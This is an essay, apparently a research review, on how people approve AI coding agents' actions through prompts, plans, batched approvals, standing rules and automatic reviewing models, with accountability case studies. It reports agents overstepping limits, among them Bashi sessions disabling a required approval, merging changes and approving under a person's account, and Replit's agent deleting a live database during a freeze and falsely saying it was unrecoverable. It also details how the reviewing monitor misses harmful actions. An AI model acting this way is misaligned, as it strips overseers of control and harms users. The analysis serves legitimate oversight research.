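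Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose tended to write fewer comments. But we would expect fewer comments even if the reviewers were as attentive as ever, because there is less to say about code that needs no changes. The agents were also updated during the study, which had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. The rising approval rates could reflect declining care, justified trust or both. The reviewers were also looking at finished code and had more time to think than an operator whose agent is waiting for an answer.

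### Why operators reject more plans than prompts

According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That may well be true, especially since a plan usually appears once per task while prompts interrupt repeatedly, but the rates could differ even if people paid equal attention to both.

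One reason is that a plan contains many steps, and an objection to any of them is enough to reject it. Suppose an operator objects to 3 per cent of steps, independently of one another. The chance of rejecting a plan with *n* steps is then 1 − 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 39 per cent when *n* is 16. Real objections are not independent and plans vary in length, but the calculation shows that operators could reject plans thirteen times as often as single steps while paying the same attention to each step.

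Plans may also be easier to judge, because an operator can tell that a plan rests on a misunderstanding of the task without knowing what every command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which is much less informative.

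Refusing a command interrupts work already under way, whereas choosing "No, keep planning" on Claude Code's plan screen asks for another draft before work begins, so rejecting a plan may be an ordinary part of settling what to do. People who use plan mode may also be those who most want to discuss the approach, and they may save it for tasks where they expect disagreement.

A rejection rate of 39 per cent does not measure how often operators catch harmful steps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers mentioned interrupting agents over misunderstood tasks more often than over risky commands, and many plan rejections may have similar causes. An operator could spend ten minutes arguing about the structure of a plan and overlook the step that empties the database. Researchers could test whether plans help people notice danger by putting the same harmful step in a plan for some operators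 and in a permission prompt for others.

### Attention and felt responsibility

People who feel less responsible for an outcome might stop reading prompts. The nearest evidence is in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), which tested ways to motivate people searching for rare targets. In one experiment, half the participants were asked to sign a pledge to do their best before searching for a letter among other letters, and those who signed missed fewer targets. The same pledge made no detectable difference when participants searched mammograms for cancers. In another experiment, however, participants missed fewer cancers after reading a passage about the harm of wrong diagnoses and the lives their effort might help save. They didn't raise more false alarms, and they took longer to decide that an image was clear.

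These results suggest that caring more about a task can make people look longer. Each group had only 20 participants, none trained to read mammograms. Kunar and colleagues also did not measure felt responsibility, which a pledge might increase, or it might just remind people to concentrate.

Attention can also fail in people who probably feel very responsible. The radiologists missed more cancers when they believed they were examining real patients than when they knew they were in an experiment, so Evans and colleagues argue that low motivation is an unlikely explanation. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that target frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. An operator might fully accept responsibility for the database and still miss the one prompt for an action that could damage it.

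Inattention could in turn change how responsible people feel afterwards. An operator who approved 40 commands without reading them may regard the clicks as a formality and attribute the loss to the agent. Another may feel worse because reading the prompt would have prevented the loss, much as Grigorev blamed himself for not checking whether the cleanup had finished. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common among people who approve agents' actions. Frequent prompts might also reduce attention and felt responsibility separately, so a correlation between the two would not show that either caused the other.

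Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning operators to see either five or 60 routine prompts before a planted harmful one, and telling half of each group that they will have to explain their approvals afterwards. They would record reading times and, before revealing any harm, ask operators how responsible they feel for what they have approved. If a loss of felt responsibility causes the inattention, operators who expect to explain themselves should feel more responsible, read for longer and show a smaller drop in how often they catch the harmful prompt after 60 routine ones. If attention declines regardless of how responsible operators feel, the drop should be just as large among those who still feel fully responsible.

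To test the opposite direction, researchers would have to change attention directly. They could make some operators type the name of the affected database before approving and others type an unrelated word, so that both groups do the same amount of work but only one has to notice what is at stake. They would then tell everyone who approved that the database was gone and ask how responsible they felt. The command would have to look reasonable even to someone who had read it. Otherwise, operators who notice the name may refuse more often, and the people who approved in each group would no longer be comparable.

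## Batched approvals and permissions granted in advance

Designers can reduce the number of prompts by letting each answer cover more actions. In a batched approval, the operator makes one decision about several actions presented together. A standing rule also applies to future requests. Even an ordinary approval can cover a batch. Grigorev allowed a whole set of deletions by letting one command, `terraform destroy`, run without knowing what it would delete.

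### Twenty changes, one of them harmful

Suppose an agent has to rename a field throughout an online shop's code and proposes edits to twenty files. Nineteen of the edits only replace the name. The remaining edit is to a script that deletes test orders every night, and it accidentally removes the condition that limits the script to test orders.

Suppose an agent wants to change twenty files, and one of the changes is harmful. If the agent asks about each file, the operator sees twenty prompts, one of which shows the harmful change by itself. Reviewing them at ten seconds each takes 200 seconds. If the agent asks once, the operator sees a list of twenty files and one button. They could still spend 200 seconds reviewing the files, and arguably should spend more, since one click approves every change. But they can also approve without opening every file. If they open five at random, they have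 a one-in-four chance of seeing the harmful change.

Asking twenty times isn't necessarily safer, because an operator who has just approved fourteen renames may barely look at the fifteenth prompt. Suppose an operator opens five of the twenty files in a batch, and that reading a harmful change properly reveals the harm 90 per cent of the time. The operator would then catch the harmful change in 22.5 per cent of batches, which is poor but better than the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught in single prompts. The 90 per cent is invented and the tasks differ, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that grouping can help if people read a few items properly instead of glancing at all of them.

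A list also lets the operator compare items, and some harms are visible only that way. One change might export customers' addresses to a file, and another might publish the folder containing that file. Each could look fine if the two appeared in separate prompts an hour apart.

Grouping can also make it slower to refuse a change. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the change to the nightly script is harmful, and that the harm would take an hour to repair. Approving it then carries an expected 12 minutes of repair work. If refusing that one change takes three minutes, the operator should refuse it. If they can only refuse the whole batch, and redoing it takes 30 minutes, approving is the sensible choice on the same evidence. Letting them leave out one file would make refusing the change worthwhile again.

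A person who answered twenty prompts can later find the one where they allowed the change to the script, but a person who approved the batch made a single decision to allow "the rename", and the deleted orders were one of its twenty consequences.

### Fifty insurance claims at a time

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna have denied very large numbers of claims in batches, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023. Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed off on the denials without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

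Internal documents showed that over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace and about 6,000 hours at three minutes per claim.

The doctors would rarely have found out that a denial was wrong. ProPublica followed one patient, a physician, after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to check for one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. The doctors did receive a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

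Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting software, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, that the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, in Becker's, adds that, according to Cigna, a physician reviews these claims individually but receives up to 50 at a time.

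Both sides therefore describe groups of up to 50 claims but disagree about whether anyone examined the claims. The 94 per cent figure doesn't help settle this, because the doctors handle only the remaining 6 per cent.

Policyholders sued Cigna in 2023. *AI lawsuits spread to health* (Axios, 2023) reported that California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with regulators in other states, and that the chair of a congressional committee had written to Cigna about how often PxDx denials were overturned on appeal. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the lawsuit continue. The health plans require a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna had argued that it complied because its doctors used the system. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reported the judge's reply that this would let an algorithm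 decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He found the case plausible but did not decide whether the plaintiffs were right. He also dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx.

In its formal answer about a month later, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary but again denied that PxDx was an algorithm. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court scheduled the trial for November 2027. Since July 2026, a law passed by the Arizona Legislature has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to exercise independent judgment.

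The dispute is about accountability and control. The patient with the vitamin D deficiency received a letter signed by a doctor who, according to the documents, had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. The doctor's signature meant she could be asked to explain the decision, but if the former employees are right, she knew nothing about the case. Her position resembles a moral crumple zone, though imperfectly, because reviewing claims was her profession.

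Batching alone can't explain the doctors' speed, because they also worked without patient files and received scorecards that counted cases. Either could have hurried them even if they had decided claims one at a time. ProPublica doesn't report how responsible the doctors felt or what share of the denials were wrong, so the share of errors they caught is unknown.

### Deciding before there is anything to decide

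Unlike a batch approval, a standing rule applies to actions nobody has proposed yet, so the operator may sensibly approve a rule that later has a terrible effect.

Suppose a developer is working on a disposable copy of a database when Claude Code asks to run `npm run reset-db`, a script that empties whichever database the project's settings specify. The developer chooses "yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form". Three weeks later the agent runs the command again, but the settings now specify the live database. The rule still applies, so the script empties that database without a prompt. The developer's only decision about the command came when there was no danger to notice.

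Rules can also permit more than the task requires. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another practitioner's agent, which had full permission, created extra files and edited the project's introductory page. Neither agent exceeded its permissions. The operators had granted broad technical access and assumed that the agent would do only what they asked.

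### Yan's comparison of three permission designs

People may also prefer not to settle things in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of these were necessary for the tasks the assistant had been given, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreaches, which went beyond the request:

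- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly about the trip
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group of 34 people allowed or denied each action. Another 44 used automatic review, where a model had sorted the actions beforehand. The model let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches. It never blocked any, so this group's results can't show how well a reviewing model blocks actions on its own.

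The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without approval.

| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
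|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaches blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more overreaches per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead under every design, so the per-action group did not block more overreach by refusing everything.

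Rules cut the number of prompts. They saved an estimated 13 seconds in total, but the confidence interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period, since people write the rules only once.

### Why the rules did not protect people

Careless "allow" rules explain few of the overreaches that ran in this group. "Allow" rules let through 15 of the 148, and participants approved the other 133 by hand. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories.

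Much of the weakness therefore came from what people did at the prompts, where they approved each of the seven overreaches more often than people in the other groups did. Selection explains part of this difference. Someone who has chosen "never" for private information doesn't see the prompt to read their messages, and would probably have refused it, so the people who do see it are more permissive on average. But selection can't explain the lower blocking rate, because that rate also counts the 31 overreaches that "never" rules stopped.

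Fatigue from answering prompts doesn't explain it either, because the group that answered the most, 18, did best. Perhaps people who wrote rules felt that they had already taken care of safety and treated any request that still reached them as acceptable, but Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

It is also debatable how many of the approvals were mistakes, because the study counts an action as an overreach if the participant didn't ask for it, whether or not it was harmful. Even among people asked to approve each action, 88 per cent allowed the call to the airport, and plenty of travellers would be glad of $12 insurance. The blocking rate therefore doesn't quite measure how often people caught mistakes. Still, participants had answered questions about similar actions beforehand, and they approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said the assistant should never take. Some may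 have reconsidered when they saw the details, and others may have found it harder to refuse an assistant in the middle of a job than to answer "never" to a question.

The drawback of "ask" is clearest for private information. Both actions in that category were overreaches, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Only ten people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known which actions would come up that day, and "ask" sounds cautious, but it postpones the decision until an assistant is waiting for an answer.

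Participants rated their agreement with "I felt in control" and four similar statements from 1 to 7. They reported a high sense of control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. The group with rules felt about as much in control as the others but let more through, which is a reason not to judge a permission design by how much control its users report. Yan didn't measure felt responsibility, which is different from felt control.

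Yan compared whole designs that differed in when people decided, how broad their decisions were and how many prompts they answered, so we can't tell which difference caused the worse results with the rules design. Narrower rules, such as one that allows messages only to people the user has named, might have worked better. No group approved several actions with one click, so the study is evidence about standing rules, not batched approvals. The study was also an 11-minute simulation with imaginary money.

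Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random but then recruited more people for the rules group alone. This possible flaw doesn't matter much, because the gap between rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points among the 94 people from the initial sample, larger than in the full sample.

Rules in a working product would probably let more unwanted actions through than these did, because the product would have to categorise tools automatically, whereas Yan had assigned every action to the right category in advance. In a separate test, Yan had a language model categorise tools from their names and descriptions, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked.

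### How much Claude Code users allow in advance

Developers who work with agents every day are much more willing to choose "allow". Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two per cent had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

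Many of the rules are broad. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow any shell command and that another 43 per cent allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Under the rule `Bash(python:*)`, an agent that needs approval to delete a folder could write a Python script that deletes it and run the script without asking, even though the rule looks like permission to use one tool.

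Anthropic doesn't say what the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who has written a rule has given close to blanket permission. If they are shares of the users with rules, about a quarter of all users have done so. The 62 per cent is also hard to interpret because it includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once for something trivial.

All these figures date from before August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A developer who switches to Manual mode to do so also reactivates any old rule allowing Python, so Claude Code will run Python scripts without the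 approval prompts the developer wanted.

Yan's participants and Claude Code's users differ in occupation and in what they stand to lose, but I suspect that timing matters too.

Yan's participants chose their rules before seeing any prompts, whereas a developer usually clicks "don't ask again" because prompts keep interrupting them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference, and the same could be true of a rule created to stop the prompts. However, 22.4 per cent of respondents to their survey refused blanket permission and wanted to be asked each time, and some interviewees combined blanket approval with a few firm exceptions for credentials or sensitive code.

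### How answerable people may feel for a broad decision

None of these studies compared how responsible people feel for single and grouped decisions, so what follows is inference.

In the ghost game, people mostly said they had caused a move only if they had chosen its direction. An operator who approves a batch called "the rename", or allows all Python commands, specifies much less than one who approves a particular deletion. By analogy, the first operator should feel less like the cause if a file is deleted. They also have more to point to, such as the nineteen changes that were fine or the three weeks in which the rule did no harm.

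However, a broad decision is easier to remember and regret than a series of small ones. Someone who wrote one rule can see that the database would still exist without it, but may not recall any of 200 prompts they clicked through. Grigorev regrets relying too much on the agent, which was also a broad choice he made well before the deletion. People might therefore feel very little responsibility while a rule is working, then a great deal once it fails.

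How responsible operators feel for a batch they approved probably depends a lot on what they could have seen. If the nightly script was on the list and they didn't open it, they can blame themselves for not looking, but they have less reason to if the list showed only "20 files changed".

With standing rules, one person can also make the decision while another bears the consequences. A colleague may have added a rule to the project's shared settings months ago. If an operator's agent then deletes tables under that rule, the deletion happens in the operator's session, even though the operator didn't write the rule or click anything and may not know the rule exists.

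## Approvals made by software in a person's name

If a colleague's old rule lets an agent delete a table, the operator can at least find the line in the settings file that allowed it. Automatic review leaves no such line because a model decides on each action as it comes up, and the operator often never learns that a decision was needed. Some teams also let agents submit approvals through a person's own account, so the record shows a human decision even when no human made one.

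### What the reviewing model receives and blocks

Many actions in Claude Code don't go through the reviewing model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits later. The model reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

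The reviewing model receives the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the exact text of a command. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the model to approve an action, and removes the output of earlier commands because an attacker's instructions could be hidden there. The model therefore lacks some facts that a careful operator could look up. In Grigorev's case, it would have received the proposed `terraform destroy` and his request to remove the duplicates, but not the contents of the state file, which listed the live database. It might have blocked the command anyway, because destroying everything in a state file goes well beyond removing duplicates.

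Anthropic has since given the model more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the model then missed 7 per cent of planted attacks, down from 12 per cent.

In Anthropic's auto mode, the model has to judge what an action would really do and whether the operator authorised it. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete a set of branches from the shared server. Auto mode is meant to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. More than twenty default rules cover other dangers, such as sending internal data elsewhere, disabling logs and deploying to a live system.

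Automatic review involves interpreting what the operator wants. Anthropic tested it on 52 harmful actions that agents had attempted in its employees' real sessions, and it missed 17 per cent, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the operator had said as consent. "Clean up the PR", for example, does not mention overwriting the branch's history. An operator can therefore be treated as having authorised a deletion by words that had nothing to do with it.

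Part of that miss rate comes from a decision to interrupt less. A quick first pass tends to block, and a slower second pass rechecks only the actions the first flagged. Adding the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of the 52 harmful actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

Authority becomes harder to trace when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so everything it does would look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the model check the instruction when the first agent hands it over.

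### When the decision comes back to the operator

When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the operator. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts, or stops if it has no interface for showing them. There are some actions the model should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server. An operator who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which at least makes it clear whose decision it was.

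Amazon's Kiro has a similar feature called "Approve for me". According to Giri and Raina, standing rules apply first, and a model reviews any action the rules don't cover. Kiro runs actions the model judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the operator when the model can't decide. If it blocks something in three consecutive steps, it hands the decision back to the operator and explains why. Giri and Raina don't describe what information the model receives, so it is hard to say which mistakes to expect.

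During one week of use inside Amazon, rules decided about 70 per cent of actions and the model reviewed the rest. About 2 per cent of the reviewed actions went to the operator, or roughly six in a thousand actions overall.

Operators may pay more attention to these few prompts than they did to the old ones. Because most routine commands are filtered out, a larger share of the commands that reach the operator are doubtful, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But an operator who has been doing something else for an hour may have little idea why the agent requested access to a file of credentials. Nobody seems to have measured how often operators catch problems in prompts like these.

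Operators also differ in whether they chose automatic review. It is off by default in Kiro but now on by default in most Claude Code plans. People who have it only by default may never have decided to delegate, and may feel less responsible for what the model allows than people who turned it on, though no study has tested this.

### Harm in manually and automatically approved sessions

In Anthropic's planted-command experiment with 1,053 testers, automatic review had the higher catch rate, but the conditions were artificial. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something fully reversible and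 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

Manually approved sessions contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of cases, compared with 2.4 per cent for automatically reviewed sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the two groups differed in who was working and on what. Developers working on a live payment system have good reason to approve commands by hand, and an agent can do more damage there than in a hobby project. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. On the other hand, sessions in auto mode can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm.

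Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag one in a thousand manual sessions and three in a thousand automatic ones. Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would then make up 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automatic ones, so manual approval would look slightly safer. Flagging rates could differ in this way if, for instance, attempts that automatic review blocked also led to flags. They could equally differ in the opposite direction, which would make automatic review look even better.

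Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared, so we can't tell how much of the gap could be due to chance. The direction of the gap is plausible because it agrees with the tester experiment, in which both kinds of review covered the same commands, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

Neither result measures felt responsibility, but together they suggest that the safer arrangement may also make it harder to say who approved any harm that does occur.

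### Seventy-one approvals at a startup

Bashi AI is a London company that builds credit-analysis software. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote code, one reviewed colleagues' changes, and one merged finished work into the product. All used Manji's own account on GitHub, the platform that stored the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the 786 changes that the three-person engineering team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Agents were involved in 657 of them, judging by explicit markers or by inference.

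The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor checks how a firm protects its clients' data. To show the auditor that it controlled changes to its code, it required an account other than the author's to approve every change to the main version. GitHub enforced this rule consistently from 3 October. After that date the team merged 263 changes into the main version, not counting routine updates by a bot, and every one had a valid approval and a passing test.

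For 71 of the changes (27 per cent), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted it. Of these, 57 also showed signs of an agent's work in the change. GitHub listed one colleague as proposing the change and another as approving it, although agents had at least helped to write the change and had submitted the approval.

It doesn't follow that nobody looked at those 71 changes. Manji had decided on some approvals and had a session pass them on, and had left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, and GitHub recorded both in the same way. The saved transcripts of agent sessions filled in some steps but not the one that mattered most:

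| Step | What GitHub and the transcripts establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Whether it carries an agent's marker, and often which session opened it | How much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | That an agent reviewed it | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | Which account and which session did so | Nothing important |
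| Merging the change | Which account did so, and usually which session or script | On whose instruction |

The other 192 changes had an engineer's approval, but software played a part in these decisions too. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. This engineer also approved two changes on condition that someone fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix.

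Because the agents worked with Manji's credentials, they could also change the approval requirement. On 25 September one session exempted administrators from it. The session and its helper agents then merged nine changes and restored the requirement about two hours after lifting it. Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents either. In August, one agent that had been told to do research and take no action merged two changes. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections to agents' behaviour, 35 of which existed only as text.

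The study covers one small company, and strict enforcement had lasted only two weeks when the study ended. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers who answered questions about their reviews. The main counts come from GitHub's records and are more reliable than the explanations. The counts are evidence about accountability and control, since Manji did not measure the catch rate or ask how responsible anyone felt for the 71 approvals.

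Manji set up the sessions, shared the account with them and kept the power to stop them, so Manji is not in a moral crumple zone. An auditor would be right to ask Manji to explain one of the 71 approvals, but nobody may be able to know whether Manji made that decision.

### Being answerable to colleagues

A second approval is supposed to add a second check, but it also makes a second person answerable. Alami, Jensen and Ernst studied this in *Accountability in Code Review* (2025) through four focus groups and 16 interviews with software engineers. In each focus group, engineers reviewed code with their peers and then had ChatGPT review it.

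Participants said that when people reviewed code, accountability spread from the author to the group. One said of approving a colleague's code, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author". ChatGPT's reviews did not have this effect. Participants said they couldn't hold a model accountable, and some missed having a reputation to protect in front of it. But they disagreed about what this meant for the author. One expected to be "the only person responsible", while another thought there would be less accountability altogether.

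A later study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), supports the first of these views. It found that when a language model was the reviewer, engineers felt answerable to their own professional standards rather than to their peers. That could be enough for a conscientious engineer, but it gives a team less to rely on when someone's standards slip.

These studies concern people's sense of accountability, so they come closer to felt responsibility than most research on agent approval. However, the focus groups in the first study used the early 2024 version of ChatGPT, and some participants complained that it couldn't see the rest of the code. Also, a person had written the code under review. When an agent writes the code instead, the human reviewer may have nobody to ask why it looks as it does.

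Reviewers seem to want a person to take responsibility for AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that they did not reject changes just because an AI had written them. The paper defines "reviewability debt" as the extra work reviewers take on when a change arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing or a human owner. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), also based on 239 practitioners, compared judgements about human-written and AI-written changes. For AI-written changes, respondents were more likely to withhold approval when uncertain, and they valued a clear statement of who owned the change. Respondents were describing what they would do, and the high approval rates at permission prompts are a reason to doubt that people always do it.

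Developers who feel responsible for a task also hand less of it to AI, though only in one respect. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft how responsible they felt for the outcomes of different tasks and where they did and did not want AI involved. They placed the answers on a five-level scale, from no AI to full automation. At the middle level, AI does the work but a developer has to approve it before it takes effect.

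Developers who felt more accountable were less willing to move from receiving suggestions to letting AI do the work (odds ratio 0.82 for each standard deviation, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). If half of developers who felt an average level of accountability would allow it, about 45 per cent of those who felt one standard deviation more would. Accountability did not reliably predict the overall level of autonomy developers accepted. It also did not reliably predict whether they would let AI decide without compulsory approval (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.76 to 1.09).

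The estimated effects of accountability on who does the work and on who makes the decisions are close, and their intervals overlap heavily, so the study doesn't show that the effects differ. It also can't show that feeling responsible causes people to delegate less, but it suggests that some of the most conscientious developers deal with the risk of approving AI's work by not asking AI to do it. One explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

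### Who was at fault at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. On 18 July he posted that Replit had gone "rogue during a code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the code. He also shared screenshots in which the agent's messages said it had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before implementing them (SFist, 2025). He accepted that every tool has flaws but asked "how could anyone on planet earth use it in production", according to The Stack.

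Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered two days later in a post that NDTV reproduced. He wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company was adding a mode in which the agent could only plan.

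Lemkin and Masad both placed the fault on Replit's side, but in different parts of it. Lemkin objected that the agent had disobeyed him. Masad's remedy would keep the agent from reaching the live data even if it disobeyed again. Lemkin had only a written instruction, with nothing to stop the agent from breaking it, and Manji was in the same position with most of the 45 corrections.

Neither man blamed Lemkin, though a stricter observer might have. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, and he seems to have believed it, although Replit's documentation described how to undo database changes. He eventually recovered the data himself. The two men's public statements are weak evidence of how responsible either felt, because one was an angry customer and the other spoke for a company that wanted to keep its customers.

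The agent's confession contributed little to accountability. The agent called its behaviour a "catastrophic failure of judgment", but it would bear no consequences, and it was wrong about whether the data could be restored. The confession resembled the first phase of accountability, in which one reports on one's own conduct, but the report was unreliable.

Amazon took the opposite position after a December 2025 outage involving Kiro, its AI coding tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes a 13-hour outage after the agent decided to delete and rebuild an environment. Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review its changes. One senior employee called the company's AI-related outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon replied that the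 interruption affected a single service in one region and resulted from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

As at Replit, the underlying fault was that the agent had access it should not have had. Masad treated the missing barrier as the vendor's failure, while Amazon treated it as the user's. The users were Amazon's own engineers, so the company did not deny that the error was internal, but it placed the fault with the people who had configured the product rather than with the product, which it sells.

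Other companies can also share the blame. After an agent running Claude deleted the database of the startup PocketOS in April 2026, the startup's representative, Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the complaint that the hosting company Railway let one request delete both the data and its backups without confirmation.

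### A responsible person or a scapegoat

Disputes over liability are a good reason to name a responsible person in advance. A model can't lose its job or pay compensation, and if no one is named, each company can blame another. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a developer who approves a confidently worded but misleading security report from an AI reviewer. If an attacker later breaks in, it is hard to say who is liable. The paper proposes that only people should be able to merge code, and that each of the AI's classifications should stay linked to the person who authorised its use.

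Naming someone may also improve decisions. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people who expected to justify a decision reasoned more carefully, while people who were asked to justify one only after they knew the result tended to defend it. They warn of "deferred answerability", where review becomes automatic and a developer doesn't have to answer for the work until something breaks. If this research applies to agents, naming someone helps only when that person knows they are named before the agent acts.

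In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that human approval of agent-written code gives only the appearance of assurance, because agents produce code faster than people can review it and reviewers often cannot see its errors when they read the changes on a screen. Monperrus would let agents approve most changes but keep human approval for high-risk ones and for regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability".

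That exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If people can't find the errors in an agent's code, they can't find them in regulated code either, so the person who signs is answerable for something they couldn't really check. Monperrus could reply that they would rely on a second agent's findings, as the engineer at Bashi did. But then their signature shows that they trusted the second agent, and they may miss the same errors it does. Monperrus presents no new experiment, so it is still unclear how often human reviewers would catch such errors.

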